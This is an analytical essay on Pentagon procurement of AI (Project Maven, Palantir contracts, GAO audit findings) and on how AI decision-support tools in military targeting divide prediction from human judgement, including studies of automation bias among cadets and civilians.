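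The Army's programme of record, the Distributed Common Ground System–Army (DCGS-A), was supposed to give analysts access to intelligence from many sources. Some units found it slow and unreliable and asked for Palantir's software instead. In 2012 the Army's own testers judged DCGS-A ineffective and unsuitable for operations. Army officials replied that it connected to far more sources than Palantir's product and left the Army less dependent on a single company.

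In December 2015 the Army asked companies to develop the next version, on terms that prevented Palantir from offering its existing product. Palantir sued the following year. American law requires agencies to buy commercial products where practicable, and in *Palantir USG v. United States* (2016) a federal judge ruled that the Army had not properly examined whether a commercial product would meet its needs. An appeals court agreed in 2018. Neither court decided that Palantir's software was better, but the Army now had to consider it, and in 2019 Palantir beat Raytheon to a contract worth more than $800 million.

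Palantir's dispute with the Army counts against the idea that procurement always favours new technology, because the Army's budget had protected an old system from a newer one. But the two sides disagreed only about which software to buy. Palantir could also rely on a statute and afford lawyers, whereas an Army linguist whose post is cut in a budget review has no similar way to make the Army reconsider.

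The Human Terrain System was a more direct attempt to buy expertise. From 2007 the Army attached small teams, including anthropologists and other social scientists, to brigades in Iraq and Afghanistan. They interviewed local people and advised commanders on local politics and customs. The Army spent more than $700 million on the programme, so the Pentagon could evidently fund expertise when it wanted to. The Army organised this expertise rather like equipment. A defence contractor, BAE Systems, recruited many of the staff, and the Army assigned teams to brigades in a fairly standard form.

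The American Anthropological Association's board condemned the Army's Human Terrain System in 2007, partly because commanders might use its social scientists' interviews to choose people to kill. Three of the social scientists died from attacks in Iraq and Afghanistan, and some recruits knew neither the language nor the region. Christopher Lamb and colleagues at the National Defense University nevertheless found in *Human Terrain Teams* (2013) that most commanders they interviewed valued their teams, although some teams were much better than others. The Army ended the programme in 2014 as its forces were leaving Afghanistan.

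An unbiased budget office might also have closed a troubled wartime programme as the war wound down, so the closure alone is weak evidence of bias. The resulting loss of expertise is more telling. Engineers can repair bad software between wars, as the Army tried to do with DCGS-A, but the teams' members took most of their knowledge with them when they left. Rebuilding such teams means recruiting and training people again, probably after the next war has started.

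### How Maven got its budget line

Pentagon leaders launched Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in surveillance video, and began dividing it among several offices in about 2022. Palantir said the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's part became a programme of record in 2023. The broader Maven Smart System did not have that status but still grew quickly.

In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir to give thousands of people at five commands access to Project Maven's AI tools (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The contract had a ceiling of $480 million, but the Pentagon orders what it needs when it needs it, so it could spend less. A year later officials raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, saying they expected more demand.

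On 9 March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record. He wanted to give it "stable funding" and make it central to CJADC2, the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors, weapons and commanders. Maven would get its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year plan, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told DefenseScoop that this was "as permanent a position as a program can get".

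Emelia Probasco thought the Pentagon's Maven platform had not really needed to become a regular programme to keep growing. The new status mattered, in her view, because the services had not taken responsibility for formal training and maintenance while Maven was outside the regular programme, and they needed a signal that it would last. The Pentagon had therefore put the platform into daily use before arranging to train people properly, and the argument for training them depended on the platform's place in the budget.

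Feinberg set an end-of-September deadline. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* lists some of the almost two dozen tasks he assigned, such as moving Maven's administration from NGA to the Pentagon's AI office and moving its contracts to an existing Army agreement with Palantir. He also let the Pentagon's research office delay any task that would interfere with delivering the platform to its users. Northern Command and Transportation Command said they had no concerns about the move.

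It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. On 22 September, Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, still described the change as ordered by Feinberg and did not say it was complete. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that in late November Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven programme. An anonymous source said that the director appointed in August no longer held the job. By then the AI office had removed most of its leaders' names from its website. It had also become the Super Intelligence Office, under an order from Trump that changed the government's term for AI.

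The uncertainty did not slow Maven's spread. Harper reports that a Pentagon official told a conference Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. The Marine Corps had previously bought access only for selected units and on one secret network. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that from 1 October its new licence covered every command, including the reserves, on any suitable network. About 5,500 Marines had used Maven in the month before an August training event.

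Under a licence like this, a unit no longer needs to make its own case for access to Maven, but it would still have to make one for another regional specialist. The unit still has to spend some staff time on the system. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps told commands to name someone to lead Maven's introduction, and that the service did not immediately disclose the contract's value. The licence can therefore look cheaper to a commander than it is, because the money comes from elsewhere and the staff hours do not appear on any invoice.

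Buying one system also creates reasons to buy others. Attendees at the same conference heard that the Pentagon was short of secure computing power and wanted Congress to fund government-owned data centres through a programme called AI Arsenal. Stanley, the head of the AI office, said the Pentagon had underestimated how long wars would last. He wanted to link Maven's operational data to supply chains so that planners could prepare for wars of 90, 120 or 180 days.

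Better supply data would help planners estimate how many missiles a 180-day war would use. It is harder to judge whether a war is likely to last 180 days, which depends on what each government wants and how much it will endure. Stanley's office has money and contractors to work on the supply data. Experts on the enemy might improve judgements about its endurance, but nobody can write a contract that guarantees this improvement.

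The American budget process, PPBE, cannot be the only reason that military commands want Maven, because NATO does not use PPBE and also bought the platform. It acquired its own version for its operational headquarters in March 2025, for an undisclosed price. NATO said the purchase took six months from setting out the requirement, one of the fastest in its history. But NATO's choice is not independent evidence, because an American general commands its operations and American commands were already using Maven.

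### What GAO found when agencies bought AI

In April 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*. The report examines 13 AI purchases, four by the Pentagon and nine by three civilian agencies. GAO read 44 contracts and agreements. It chose the purchases for variety, so its findings do not show how common each problem is.

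Suppliers sometimes offered AI that agencies had not requested. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and buys supplies for other agencies, was buying software to track maintenance when the supplier added a chatbot. The Department of Veterans Affairs acquired medical software that included AI features, although it had not specifically required AI. Buying this way can bring improvements sooner, but the contract may lack terms on costs or on what happens if the model becomes less reliable. Both examples come from civilian agencies, so they are weak evidence about the Pentagon.

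NGA officials told GAO that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. They then found that they could not hold companies to weekly deliveries. Later contracts included clearer requirements and measures of model performance. Maven's managers also tested several companies' products through small contracts before committing to larger ones, and assembled teams of engineers, testers and security specialists to advise on purchases.

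Officials at all five agencies that the auditors asked about procurement problems, including the Pentagon, said they had too little access to technical experts such as data scientists and software engineers. This shortage makes it harder to judge what a system can do, though it is separate from any shortage of the linguists and regional specialists a commander needs to understand an enemy. VA officials said their limited expertise had made it hard to write good criteria for choosing between companies. A buyer in that position has to rely more on the seller's account of the product.

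A better-informed buyer can refuse an AI system that costs too much. The Army wanted AI to help crews of its planned XM-30 infantry vehicle find targets, and received proposals with licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year. For the whole fleet, that would have come to more than $500 million a year, on top of the price of the vehicles. The Army rejected the proposals and began looking for cheaper terms. But officials on another Army programme, Project Linchpin, warned that buyers often consider only the cost of training a model and forget the computing equipment it will need for years afterwards. At the programming stage, this makes an AI system look cheaper than it is, especially compared with a linguist, whose salary is much harder to underestimate.

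The auditors also found that most of the purchases were for services. Some officials who managed the most sophisticated systems thought the supplier's support affected results more than the quality of its algorithms did. So an AI contract often buys human expertise in running the software, but much of that expertise stays with the company.

Auditors studied AI purchases at the Pentagon and three other agencies, none of which required officials to collect lessons from them. One of the agencies, the Department of Veterans Affairs, had abandoned a tool for spotting signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey answers because the improvement was too small to justify the cost. Its staff did not write down what they had learned, although the department had several other AI projects for preventing suicide. All four agencies agreed to change their policies. Until they do, an official considering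 a new proposal may have the company's evidence of success but no record of similar products that failed.

### How much influence do vendors have?

On 4 August 2026 Feinberg signed a one-page memorandum titled "Funding Palantir". He told officials to provide up to $243.9 million for the company's services until the end of March 2027 and to look for ways to continue until the end of 2028. He praised Palantir for helping the Pentagon understand delays in making munitions, but did not specify which products the money would buy or which accounts it would come from, according to Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*. Feinberg started with the supplier, whereas officials in the formal budget process start with a need and choose a supplier later.

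Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, points out that Feinberg gave none of the justifications required for awarding work without competition. An unnamed Pentagon official defended the memorandum as "standard practice" and said the department issued similar ones for many companies, but would not name another company. The official linked the memorandum to Business Operators for National Defense, a programme that brings private-sector executives into the Pentagon to speed up weapons production. Jamison (2026), in *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027*, reports that Feinberg launched the programme in February and hoped to recruit about 250 executives.

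Critics suspect political favour, and Burger pointed to the close relationship between Palantir's chairman, Peter Thiel, and the vice president. These ties justify asking for more disclosure, but they do not show that Thiel influenced any particular contract, and Palantir's growth in the Pentagon began under earlier administrations. Probasco gave a simpler explanation, that Maven spread because people liked it.

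The military also has practical reasons to concentrate its purchases. In August 2025 the Army merged 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years, which let it avoid reseller fees and order software faster. But the agreement also makes it easier to order more from Palantir than to try a competitor, and Feinberg told officials to move Maven's contracts into it. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that if Maven became the Pentagon's main command platform, the military would be locked in for a decade. In its fiscal 2027 budget documents, the Pentagon asked for more than $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven, more than the whole contract ceiling a year earlier.

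Companies sell human skills as well. During the Iraq War, the Army awarded a contract worth up to $4.6 billion for interpreters and translators. That contract suggests that funding depends more on having a sponsor with something to sell than on whether the product is a machine. An interpreter can tell a commander what a local politician said, but judging whether the politician means it may take years of experience with the country. Few companies have a reason to press Congress for a regional specialist who spends most of the next decade reading newspapers and getting to know people.

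### Does the process favour technology or established programmes?

Many software companies and reformers complain, on the contrary, and with good evidence, that the budget process starves new technology of funding. Maven took nearly nine years to get from launch to Feinberg's order. *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) reports that an official blamed Congress for delaying an earlier reorganisation of the project. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended replacing PPBE, partly because it responds too slowly to changes in technology. The Army officials on Project Linchpin told GAO that developing a system for five years and then maintaining it makes little sense for AI.

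Programme-of-record status can be part of the problem. DCGS-A had the status for years, which helped the Army keep a system that many of its analysts disliked. Probasco and her colleagues think Maven would not have grown so fast if it had received the status earlier, because it benefited from having very little structure. Probasco worried that the new status might stifle the innovation that had made Maven popular.

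The process favours whatever is already in the five-year plan, rather than technology over people in general. Congress gives the Pentagon roughly as much for military pay as for buying equipment, and large military units keep their funding from year to year without demonstrating anything to a budget office. A small group of regional specialists and a small software company are both at a disadvantage in that plan.

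Software companies have better ways around the normal process than outside experts do. In July 2025 the Pentagon used agreements outside the normal contracting rules to offer four leading AI companies up to $200 million each. It also runs an online marketplace called Tradewinds. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), Stanley says that a company can meet the legal requirement for competition there by submitting a five-minute video, and that choosing a supplier with such methods now takes days instead of months. The Pentagon also has special powers to hire outside experts, but the jobs usually last only a few years, and each annual budget still has to cover the salary.

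Stanley also admitted that even on the faster route, getting from the first announcement to permission to run software on military networks can take 18 months, and he wants to shorten that as well. Part of the delay comes from checking that the software is secure, which requires people with the technical skills that agencies told GAO they lacked.

These cases show which purchases the rules make easier, but not how often commanders went without specialists because the money went to software. Maven might have won funding against any competitor, and the Army might have closed the Human Terrain System under any budget rules. A fairer test would track which software and staffing proposals of similar cost won funding in the same budget round. It would also need to include requests for specialists that officers never submitted because they expected them to be rejected.

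## What do AI decision-support tools do, and what do they leave to people?

Maven is a decision-support system. It organises information, makes predictions and recommends options, while a person formally decides. It has made some parts of a decision much faster, such as finding vehicles in drone video and working out which aircraft could strike them. But somebody still has to decide how much a target is worth and how much harm to risk in hitting it, and a busy staff can skip that step without noticing.

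### How Maven works

Much of the public information about Maven comes from Palantir, officials who support the system, and a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Two accounts that draw on such material agree on the main steps. The friendly one is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, and the hostile one is Kevin Baker's *Kill Chain* (2026), an essay on the history of military targeting.

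1. Maven combines data from many sources on one map. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 sources. They can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents.
2. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, search the pictures for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one. Analysts check the labels.
3. An officer turns a detection into a formal target with three clicks. The target joins others on a board with a column for each stage of the process, and moves from left to right as staff work on it.
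4. The software matches the target with aircraft and weapons and ranks the combinations as possible courses of action. The officer can compare how soon each aircraft could strike, how far it would fly and how much fuel it would need.
5. The officer chooses an option. Depending on who is using the system, the choice goes to another officer for approval or straight to the unit that will carry it out. Staff then watch the results through the same sensors.

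Staffs used to do this work on eight or nine separate systems and copy information between them by hand. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that they spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Since late 2024 Maven has also included large language models, which answer questions about documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help draft plans.

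The best public evidence of the time saved comes from Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison favours Maven because the larger staff was fighting a real war, but even a much smaller saving would be useful. The exercises measured how much work a small staff could do but not whether it chose the right targets, so they do not establish CSIS's conclusion that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgement.

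The Pentagon is now extending Maven to logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budget data. Cameron Stanley, the head of its AI office, told a conference in September 2026 that commanders who once waited hours for satellite images now receive them in minutes, with possible targets already marked. He said the aim was "making better decisions faster", Defense One reported.

### Prediction and judgement

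In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, a former Navy intelligence officer who studies military technology, divide a decision into parts to work out which ones a machine can take over. One part is prediction, which they define as using available data to fill in missing information. This includes recognising a truck in a photograph as well as forecasting the future. Another is judgement, which they define as deciding how much each possible outcome matters.

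Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, illustrates the difference between prediction and judgement with the decision to take an umbrella. A weather model can estimate the chance of rain, but the decision also depends on how much you dislike getting wet compared with carrying an umbrella, so two people can sensibly make different choices from the same forecast.

In an earlier essay for Brookings, Goldfarb and Lindsay sorted military tasks by how much data is available and how easily people can define what they want.

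| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Logistics and administration: machines do well | Targeting errors: machines may act on bad predictions |
| Difficult or disputed goals | Intelligence and planning: people and machines work together | Strategy and command: people do better |

Maven's move into logistics fits this table well, because supply staffs keep plenty of records and usually know what they want to deliver. Budgeting is a harder case because a budget ranks a government's priorities, and the accounts, though full of data, cannot show which priority should come first.

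### A threshold for acting

Suppose that analysts using Maven identify a warehouse as a probable store of missile launchers. Let p be the probability that they are right, V the value of destroying the launchers, and L the loss if the building turns out to be something else, such as a factory full of workers. A strike gains V with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p. On this simple test, an officer should approve the strike if:

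pV > (1 − p)L

Rearranging this gives the lowest probability that would justify a strike:

p > L / (L + V)

Only the ratio of L to V matters, so V can be set to 1. The table shows two officers who both accept that p is 0.9 but disagree about how bad a mistake would be.

| Loss from a mistake (L) | Expected gain (pV) | Expected loss ((1 − p)L) | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.83 | Approve |
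| 20 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.95 | Refuse |

The decision changes when L passes 9. A better model might raise p to 0.94, but the second officer should still refuse. The software supplies p, and people must supply V and L. An article in War on the Rocks describes setting those two values as both a military and an ethical judgement, because the decision-maker has to value the objective and human life in the same units.

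A model's score of 0.9 is a reliable probability only if the model is right nine times in ten when it gives that score under present conditions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that AI systems often fail when conditions differ from those in their training data. The score may also cover less than the officer needs to know. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an American raid in Syria in 2019, during which Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men. A survivor told the broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home, but the American military rejected his claim. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but that did not establish that the people inside were enemies.

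The law of war adds limits that this sum does not include. If the launchers were important enough to make V 100 while L stayed at 20, the threshold would fall to 0.17, and a strike would be justified by the sum even if the building had only a 30 per cent chance of holding them. But attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and they may not deliberately attack civilians, however valuable the result. They must also refrain from attacking if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. That rule applies even when they have identified the target correctly, although the sum then includes no loss.

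The sum also leaves out the option of waiting for another look. The sum is even less useful for strategic decisions, such as whether to start a war, because a government cannot list all the possible outcomes and its members often disagree about what the war is for.

### How judgement can drop out

A fixed threshold can hide a judgement about V and L. Suppose a headquarters sets a cut-off of 0.85 for isolated launch sites in a desert. That cut-off implies that a mistaken strike does about 5.7 times as much harm as a correct strike does good. A month later the staff apply it in a crowded city, where L is 20 and the threshold should be 0.95. A building with a score of 0.9 passes when it should fail. Every officer involved can truthfully say that the building met the standard, although nobody has decided that mistakes matter no more in the city than in the desert.

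Fixed rules can still be useful. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out in the Brookings essay that a commander who can define the right response in advance can apply one judgement to many cases. This works when the cases are alike. Setting the response in advance also moves decisions towards the top of an organisation, away from the junior officer who may be the first to notice that a case is different.

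Ranked lists raise a similar problem. If software ranks aircraft by how soon they can strike, the first aircraft on the list may carry a larger bomb than the second. The ranking then puts saving a few minutes ahead of avoiding the extra damage, unless somebody adds the damage to the calculation. A list of ways to strike may also omit the option of not striking. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, imagines a screen full of possible targets and aircraft with only minutes of fuel left. When the software highlights one building, the commander focuses on it. The commander can still choose another, but has to use some of those minutes to look for a reason.

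Missing judgements can be even harder to notice in a plan, because a good plan looks like the result of many decisions. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (2026), Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner, describes using language models at the headquarters of US Forces Japan, mainly Anthropic's Claude inside Maven. The models quickly produced tidy plans with balanced objectives and long lists of tasks. Denzel says he has seen staffs treat such recommendations as decisions, even though the plans did not establish which objective should take priority when there was not enough money or time for all of them.

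He calls this using AI as a "planning optimizer". An optimiser needs a goal, and choosing the goal is often the hardest part of a campaign. More data would not help, because a commander has to set the priorities and answer for them. Staff work used to be slow, which forced planners to spend time on conflicts between goals. A language model can produce a plan in seconds that obscures these conflicts, and the commander may never learn they existed.

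Denzel also found a better way to use the models. His headquarters had to keep forces ready, manage the alliance with Japan and carry out American policy, often at the same time. The planners asked the models for several descriptions of the headquarters' purpose, and each one neglected some part of the work. They showed the commander where each description failed rather than picking the neatest. The commander decided to keep three separate roles, each with its own priorities. The models let the planners try out ideas with little effort, and the flaws in the descriptions helped them find the question that the commander had to settle.

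This is one planner's account of one headquarters, and he doesn't compare its staff with one that worked without AI. But it identifies a weakness in testing these tools only for accuracy. *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College article, argues that reliability is a reasonable test of a model that classifies objects or summarises information, but a much poorer test of one that generates plans. A plan can avoid the main choice even if every statement in it is correct.

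### Does cheap prediction make judgement more important?

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to make people more important in war. They reason from the economics of complements, which are goods that people use together. When bread becomes cheaper, people buy more of it and want more butter. Likewise, when AI makes predictions easier to produce, people in an armed force have many more decisions to make. A staff that goes from examining 10 possible targets a day to examining 1,000 has 990 more judgements to make each day.

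In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb treat judgement as the effort of working out what each possible situation would be worth. They find that prediction and judgement are complements as long as judgement is not too difficult. When the number of possible situations is very large, the effect of better prediction depends heavily on whether it allows the decision to be automated. War has a very large number of possible situations, and some of the judgements are extremely difficult, so prediction and judgement may not be complements in the decisions that matter most.

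Armed forces will not necessarily supply more judgement, even though Goldfarb and Lindsay are probably right that it becomes more valuable. A headquarters that runs short of judgement may get no warning, because the list of targets is still full and the plan still looks complete. The incentives described in earlier sections make this worse, since superiors can count targets more easily than questions that nobody asked.

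Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote the Brookings essay in 2020, before language models could draft a convincing campaign plan. A planner can now use a model to suggest values for V and L as well as p. The boundary between prediction and judgement therefore depends more on who has the authority to choose than on what a machine can produce. If a commander accepts a model's suggestion that one objective matters five times as much as another, the commander has still made a judgement, perhaps without thinking about it.

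### Institutions and the limits of automation

In his 2023 article, Lindsay puts more weight on institutions, meaning the shared rules, standards and routines that let people work together. Commercial AI does well partly because companies have reliable records, enforceable contracts and customers who behave fairly predictably. War has much less of this. Enemies hide, lie and change their methods, and people on the same side disagree about what they are trying to achieve.

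Lindsay tests the idea against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell proposed for tasks that suit machine learning. The task should have:

- well-defined inputs and outputs
- a large set of past examples
- clear feedback on success
- no need for long reasoning that depends on common sense
- no need to explain each decision in detail
- some tolerance for error
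- a pattern that does not change quickly
- no need for physical dexterity

Finding a missile launcher in a satellite image meets several of these conditions, especially if the enemy has not disguised it, but predicting whether bombing will make a government negotiate meets very few. Past wars provide only a few examples, all of them different, and an analyst may wait years to learn whether a prediction was right. Even then, nobody can be sure what the government would have done without the bombing.

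Lindsay's warning to prepare for disappointment, and his joke that war at machine speed would always be ten years away, now look unconvincing. Within three years, American forces were using Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in a day. Language models have also become much better at long chains of reasoning, which weakens one of the eight conditions. The conditions about data, feedback and changing behaviour remain more convincing because they concern war itself rather than the quality of the model.

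Lindsay's underlying theory is consistent with Maven's success. An air force that attacks known sites has target databases, standard procedures and trained staff, which are the institutions that AI needs. But the theory would be untestable if every success counted as proof of strong institutions and every failure as proof of weak ones. A fair test would require researchers to rate the institutions around a task before they knew how well the software had performed. They could use the eight conditions to do this, although Lindsay applies them to war in general and does not score particular tasks.

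### Efficiency and control

Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) argue in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* that the problem is what armed forces want from the technology. They distinguish efficiency, which means saving time and labour, from efficacy, which means achieving the purpose of the war. A targeting staff can become faster and more precise without getting any closer to victory, and because there is always more time to save, armed forces can pursue efficiency indefinitely.

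Barrett-Taylor and Wilde also see targeting systems as a means of control within armed forces, because whoever decides which data counts as knowledge gains influence over everyone who has other kinds of data. Their example is the Army's Human Terrain teams, whose interviews did not fit easily into the targeting process. They argue that as remote surveillance and strikes took over, commanders set this work aside and returned to information they could process in familiar ways.

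The argument about efficiency has some support from the Pentagon. At the conference where he admitted that the Pentagon had underestimated how long wars would last, Stanley praised Maven for helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran. He called the result "magic on the battlefield", as Harper reported. He was measuring success by the number of targets struck, not by progress towards ending the war.

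Barrett-Taylor and Wilde's other evidence is weaker. They note that large-scale targeting did not defeat the Taliban and had not forced Russia or Hamas to give up. But it is harsh to judge any tool by whether it can win a war alone, and Ukraine might have done much worse without precise strikes. The claim about control is even harder to judge. The Human Terrain programme ended as the Army was leaving Afghanistan, so a struggle over institutional power is only one possible explanation for its end. To support the claim, a historian would need records showing that officers chose a targeting system because it increased their influence, or ignored useful knowledge because it threatened that influence.

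### The targeting bureaucracy

Baker wrote *Kill Chain* after American forces struck a school in Minab, in southern Iran, in February 2026, when much of the debate was about whether Claude had chosen the target. He thinks this was the wrong question, because the detection models and the language model matter less than the bureaucracy around them, which Maven has made faster and smaller. Meetings and reviews look like waste to a software company, but they gave people a chance to notice when a case did not fit the rules.

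His best example of useful delay comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A study by Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe found that British officers, who led some shifts in the centre that directed urgent air strikes, took longer than the Americans to weigh risks before approving an attack. Their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant harm to civilians or their property. This suggests that the delay helped, but the British also worked under stricter rules about what they could attack. Those rules, or easier targets, may explain the good results as much as the slower pace does.

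Baker also discusses NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which happened because the CIA had worked out the wrong location for a Yugoslav government office. The embassy had moved, and the military's database did not include its new address. Several reviews missed the error because each relied on the one before. The case supports Baker's claim that the process can matter more than any algorithm, but it also complicates his argument, because this process was much slower and involved many more people. Extra time and staff do not help much if everyone checks the same bad record.

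Baker probably underrates language models. He argues that they do not find targets, which fits other public descriptions, and that replacing one is often a simple change of settings. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that integrating a new model into classified systems takes a great deal of work, according to CSIS. An anonymous official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Denzel's headquarters was using one to help define its purpose, a task closer to strategy than detecting vehicles is.

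### What human approval covers

American commanders say that people, not software, make the decisions. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who was running the war against Iran, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He said AI sorted through data in seconds so that leaders could decide faster than the enemy (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). Even in Baker's description of Maven, an officer chooses from the options, so in this narrow sense Cooper's statement is consistent with the public evidence.

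Whether approving a target amounts to judgement depends partly on how much time people have. By 2024 the Army's goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Baker calculates that in a team of 20 this would give each person 72 seconds per decision, hardly enough to question where a target came from. The actual pace in Iran was much slower. Striking 13,000 targets in 38 days works out at about 14 an hour, and even the 1,000 on the first day at about 42 an hour. Officers also considered targets that they did not strike, and may have prepared many others before the war, so these averages do not show how long anyone spent on a particular building. They do suggest that using Maven did not inevitably leave people only seconds to decide.

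Approval is also only one of the points at which people shape a decision. Lindsay objects to the phrase "man in the loop" because a real military system contains many loops. People also choose the training images, update the database of buildings, and set the cut-off above which a detection becomes a possible target. The officer who approves or refuses at the end may have no way to check any of this. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to ensure real control over decisions made with AI.

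There is less evidence that these tools improve people's decisions than that people still make the decisions. Shabibi examined American operations in Somalia, where Maven's software arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians, reporting instead that the harm increased. The military has not revealed which strikes used Maven, so the software may have had nothing to do with the increase. This secrecy also prevents officials from showing the public that the software helped.

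It also obscures who is responsible for V and L. If an officer approves a strike because it passed a cut-off that somebody else chose, the person who chose the cut-off made part of the decision. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde borrow the economist Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that shifts responsibility from people to a process. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI company, made a more practical complaint in November 2026, when the Pentagon would not confirm who was in charge of Maven. He told Vincent that who runs such a program "isn't a minor detail."

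## Do officers defer to algorithms?

An officer who approves a target in Maven may have weighed the evidence or may simply have gone along with the software. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation when it is wrong. The opposite tendency, to reject one when it is right, is called algorithm aversion. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, complains that legal and ethical scholars often assume automation bias in targeting without evidence. Researchers have tested cadets and serving personnel and mostly found less deference than the critics expected.

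### A baseline from nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had only 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

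In most rounds, a supposed teammate then offered advice, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had completed "extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it, and whether the advice was right. Participants were more likely to switch for a human than for an AI when the adviser had finished training, but the reverse was true when it had not.

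Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores switched after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with moderate scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

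The curve measures how easily an AI persuades people, not how often they make mistakes, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. People with a little knowledge are the easiest to persuade, so how well they do will depend on how reliable the system is.

### Cadets at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

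The cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 11.6 per cent for the civilians. Kahn and colleagues also give 14 and 23 per cent for what looks like the same measure, and do not explain the discrepancy. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets, but they changed their answers more often when the adviser had finished its testing (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when it had not (4.6 per cent).

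Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it was a sensible response to what the cadets knew. But the advisers described as fully tested were no more accurate than the others, because the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random. The cadets were responding to a label, which in a real headquarters would come from the organisation that chose the system or the company that sold it.

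The researchers measured both kinds of error in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer (automation bias) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch after correct advice (algorithm aversion) | 45.1% | 44.4% |

These percentages appear to be shares of all the rounds, although the AI was wrong in only about half of them. After adjusting for age, sex, AI background and other differences, Kahn and colleagues estimate that civilians followed the AI in 18.2 per cent of the rounds it got wrong, and cadets in 8.3 per cent.

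The aversion figures are much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues say they looked at cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but their table seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If 236 cadets each do five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involve AI advice, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice. The table has 516, which is nearly all of them. In that case, a cadet who was right the first time, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would count as averse to algorithms. Cadets got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right. If they did nearly as well in the easier rounds, most of their "aversion" consisted of sticking to a correct answer.

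The evidence on automation bias is better, but it does not establish why the cadets did well. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were more cautious about it. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed. Yet in the adjusted comparison, being at West Point predicted whether a person would follow wrong advice, while their AI background did not.

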